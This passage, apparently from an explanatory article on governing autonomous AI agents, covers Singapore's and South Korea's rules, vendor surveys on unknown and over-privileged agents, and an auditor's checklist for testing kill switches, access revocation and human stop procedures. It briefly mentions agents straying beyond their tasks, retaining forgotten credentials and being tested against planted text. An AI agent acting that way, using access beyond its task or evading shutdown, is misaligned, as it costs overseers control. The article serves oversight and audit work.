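Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released official guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit each agent's tools and data to what its task needs, to give agents their own identities, and to prepare ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also advises them to decide which actions need a person's approval and to watch for approval fatigue.

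This framework is voluntary, but a company that ignored it might find it hard to explain why to a customer or a court after an incident. The same is true of the Five Eyes guidance.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding and requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. As with the EU's Act, its rules depend on what a system is used for, such as medical care or lending, and there are no separate rules for agents. A company that operates in several countries could reasonably build one kill switch to meet both Article 14 of the EU's Act and the Singapore framework, because everything in them would benefit the invoice agent anyway.

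### How far practice has come

There is little good evidence about how many organisations can stop their agents. The best-known figures come from one academic review and two surveys sponsored by security vendors.

| Finding | Sample and date | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 30 agents lacked a documented way to stop them, although they ran autonomously | Prominent agents, reviewed up to the end of 2025 | University researchers |
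| 82% of organisations had found an agent they didn't know about in the past year | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Token Security |
| 21% had a formal process for retiring agents | The same survey | Token Security |
| 70% said AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same job | 205 security and infrastructure leaders, published in February 2026 | Teleport |

The first row comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They studied mainly what developers had published, so they could have missed a stop button that a product's manual doesn't mention, or counted one that fails in use. They also noted that some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment. JetStream and MuleSoft describe the same problem, but they have products to sell, unlike the researchers.

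The survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Token Security, is the same one that found few organisations blocking straying agents automatically. Together, its figures suggest that many forgotten agents still hold working credentials, since an organisation can't retire an agent it doesn't know about. But the figures count organisations rather than agents, so a company that found one abandoned trial counts the same as one that found 500 live agents with access to customer data.

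The margins of error, about four percentage points for the 82% and about six for Teleport's 70%, assume that the respondents were a random sample, which they almost certainly were not. People who answer a survey about agent security probably use agents more, or worry about them more, than people who ignore it. The sponsors also choose the questions, and both sell products for the problems they found. The figures are good enough to show that unknown agents and excess access are common, but not exactly how common.

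### Why incident rates don't show that least privilege works

Teleport also reported that 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had had an incident, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. The comparison doesn't show that narrowing access prevents more than three-quarters of incidents.

The organisations may differ in other ways, such as how many agents they run. Suppose every agent has a 5% chance of causing an incident each year, whatever its access. An organisation with *n* agents then has this chance of at least one incident:

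1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 4 agents the chance is about 19%, and with 28 it is about 76%. So even if least privilege had no effect, the survey could show almost the same gap just because the careful organisations ran fewer agents. Careful organisations probably also test their models better, train their staff more and give agents lower-risk work.

Causation could also run the other way, because investigators look closely at an agent's permissions after an incident and often find too many. An organisation that has had no incident may never have checked, so its security chief may sincerely report that its agents have only the access they need. A company with poor monitoring could wrongly report both least privilege and no incidents.

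A stronger study would narrow access for a randomly chosen group of agents and leave the others unchanged. The company with 40 payment agents could do this while it introduces a new policy. It could narrow access for 20 agents in the first three months and for the other 20 in the next three, and compare the two groups during the first period. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, so it would count attempts to use a tool outside the task, wrong payments and the money lost in each. It should also count the valid invoices that each group failed to pay, since an agent with no access would cause no incidents but would also pay no invoices.

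A payment limit caps the loss from each wrong payment, however often wrong payments occur, so the case for least privilege doesn't depend on the survey. But because the survey is weak, nobody knows how much narrower permissions reduce the number of incidents across real organisations.

### What an auditor should ask for

Most of the documents an auditor receives about these controls describe what the company intends to do, so the auditor should also test the controls. The auditor should choose which agents to test and when, because a team that picks its own example will pick one that works. Small samples can also mislead. If 2 of 40 agents have a broken kill switch, an auditor who tests ten at random will miss both about 56% of the time. Where drills are automated and safe, it is better to test all 40.

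| Claim | Proof | Sign that the proof is hollow |
|---|---|---|
| "We know all our agents" | The register matches cloud bills, network records and the list of issued keys | The company compiled both lists from the same register |
| "The agent has only the access it needs" | Permissions read from the live systems, and a forbidden action that those systems refuse | A policy document, or a test that only asks the model to refuse |
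| "We can revoke access within a minute" | The payment system's log shows it refusing a copied token | A success message from the identity service |
| "The kill switch stops everything" | A drill that includes sub-agents, queued payments and scheduled runs, timed from the receiving systems' logs | The drill used an idle agent, or took place before the last change to the gateway |
| "Someone can stop it at any hour" | An unannounced test at 3:00 on a Sunday | A rota with phone numbers that nobody has called |
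| "We can work without it" | Clerks have recently paid a day's urgent invoices by hand | The plan names people who have left or lost their access |
| "It is safe to let it pay alone" | Test results for the current model and instructions, including duplicates and planted text | The tests cover an older model, or the only evidence is that nobody has complained |
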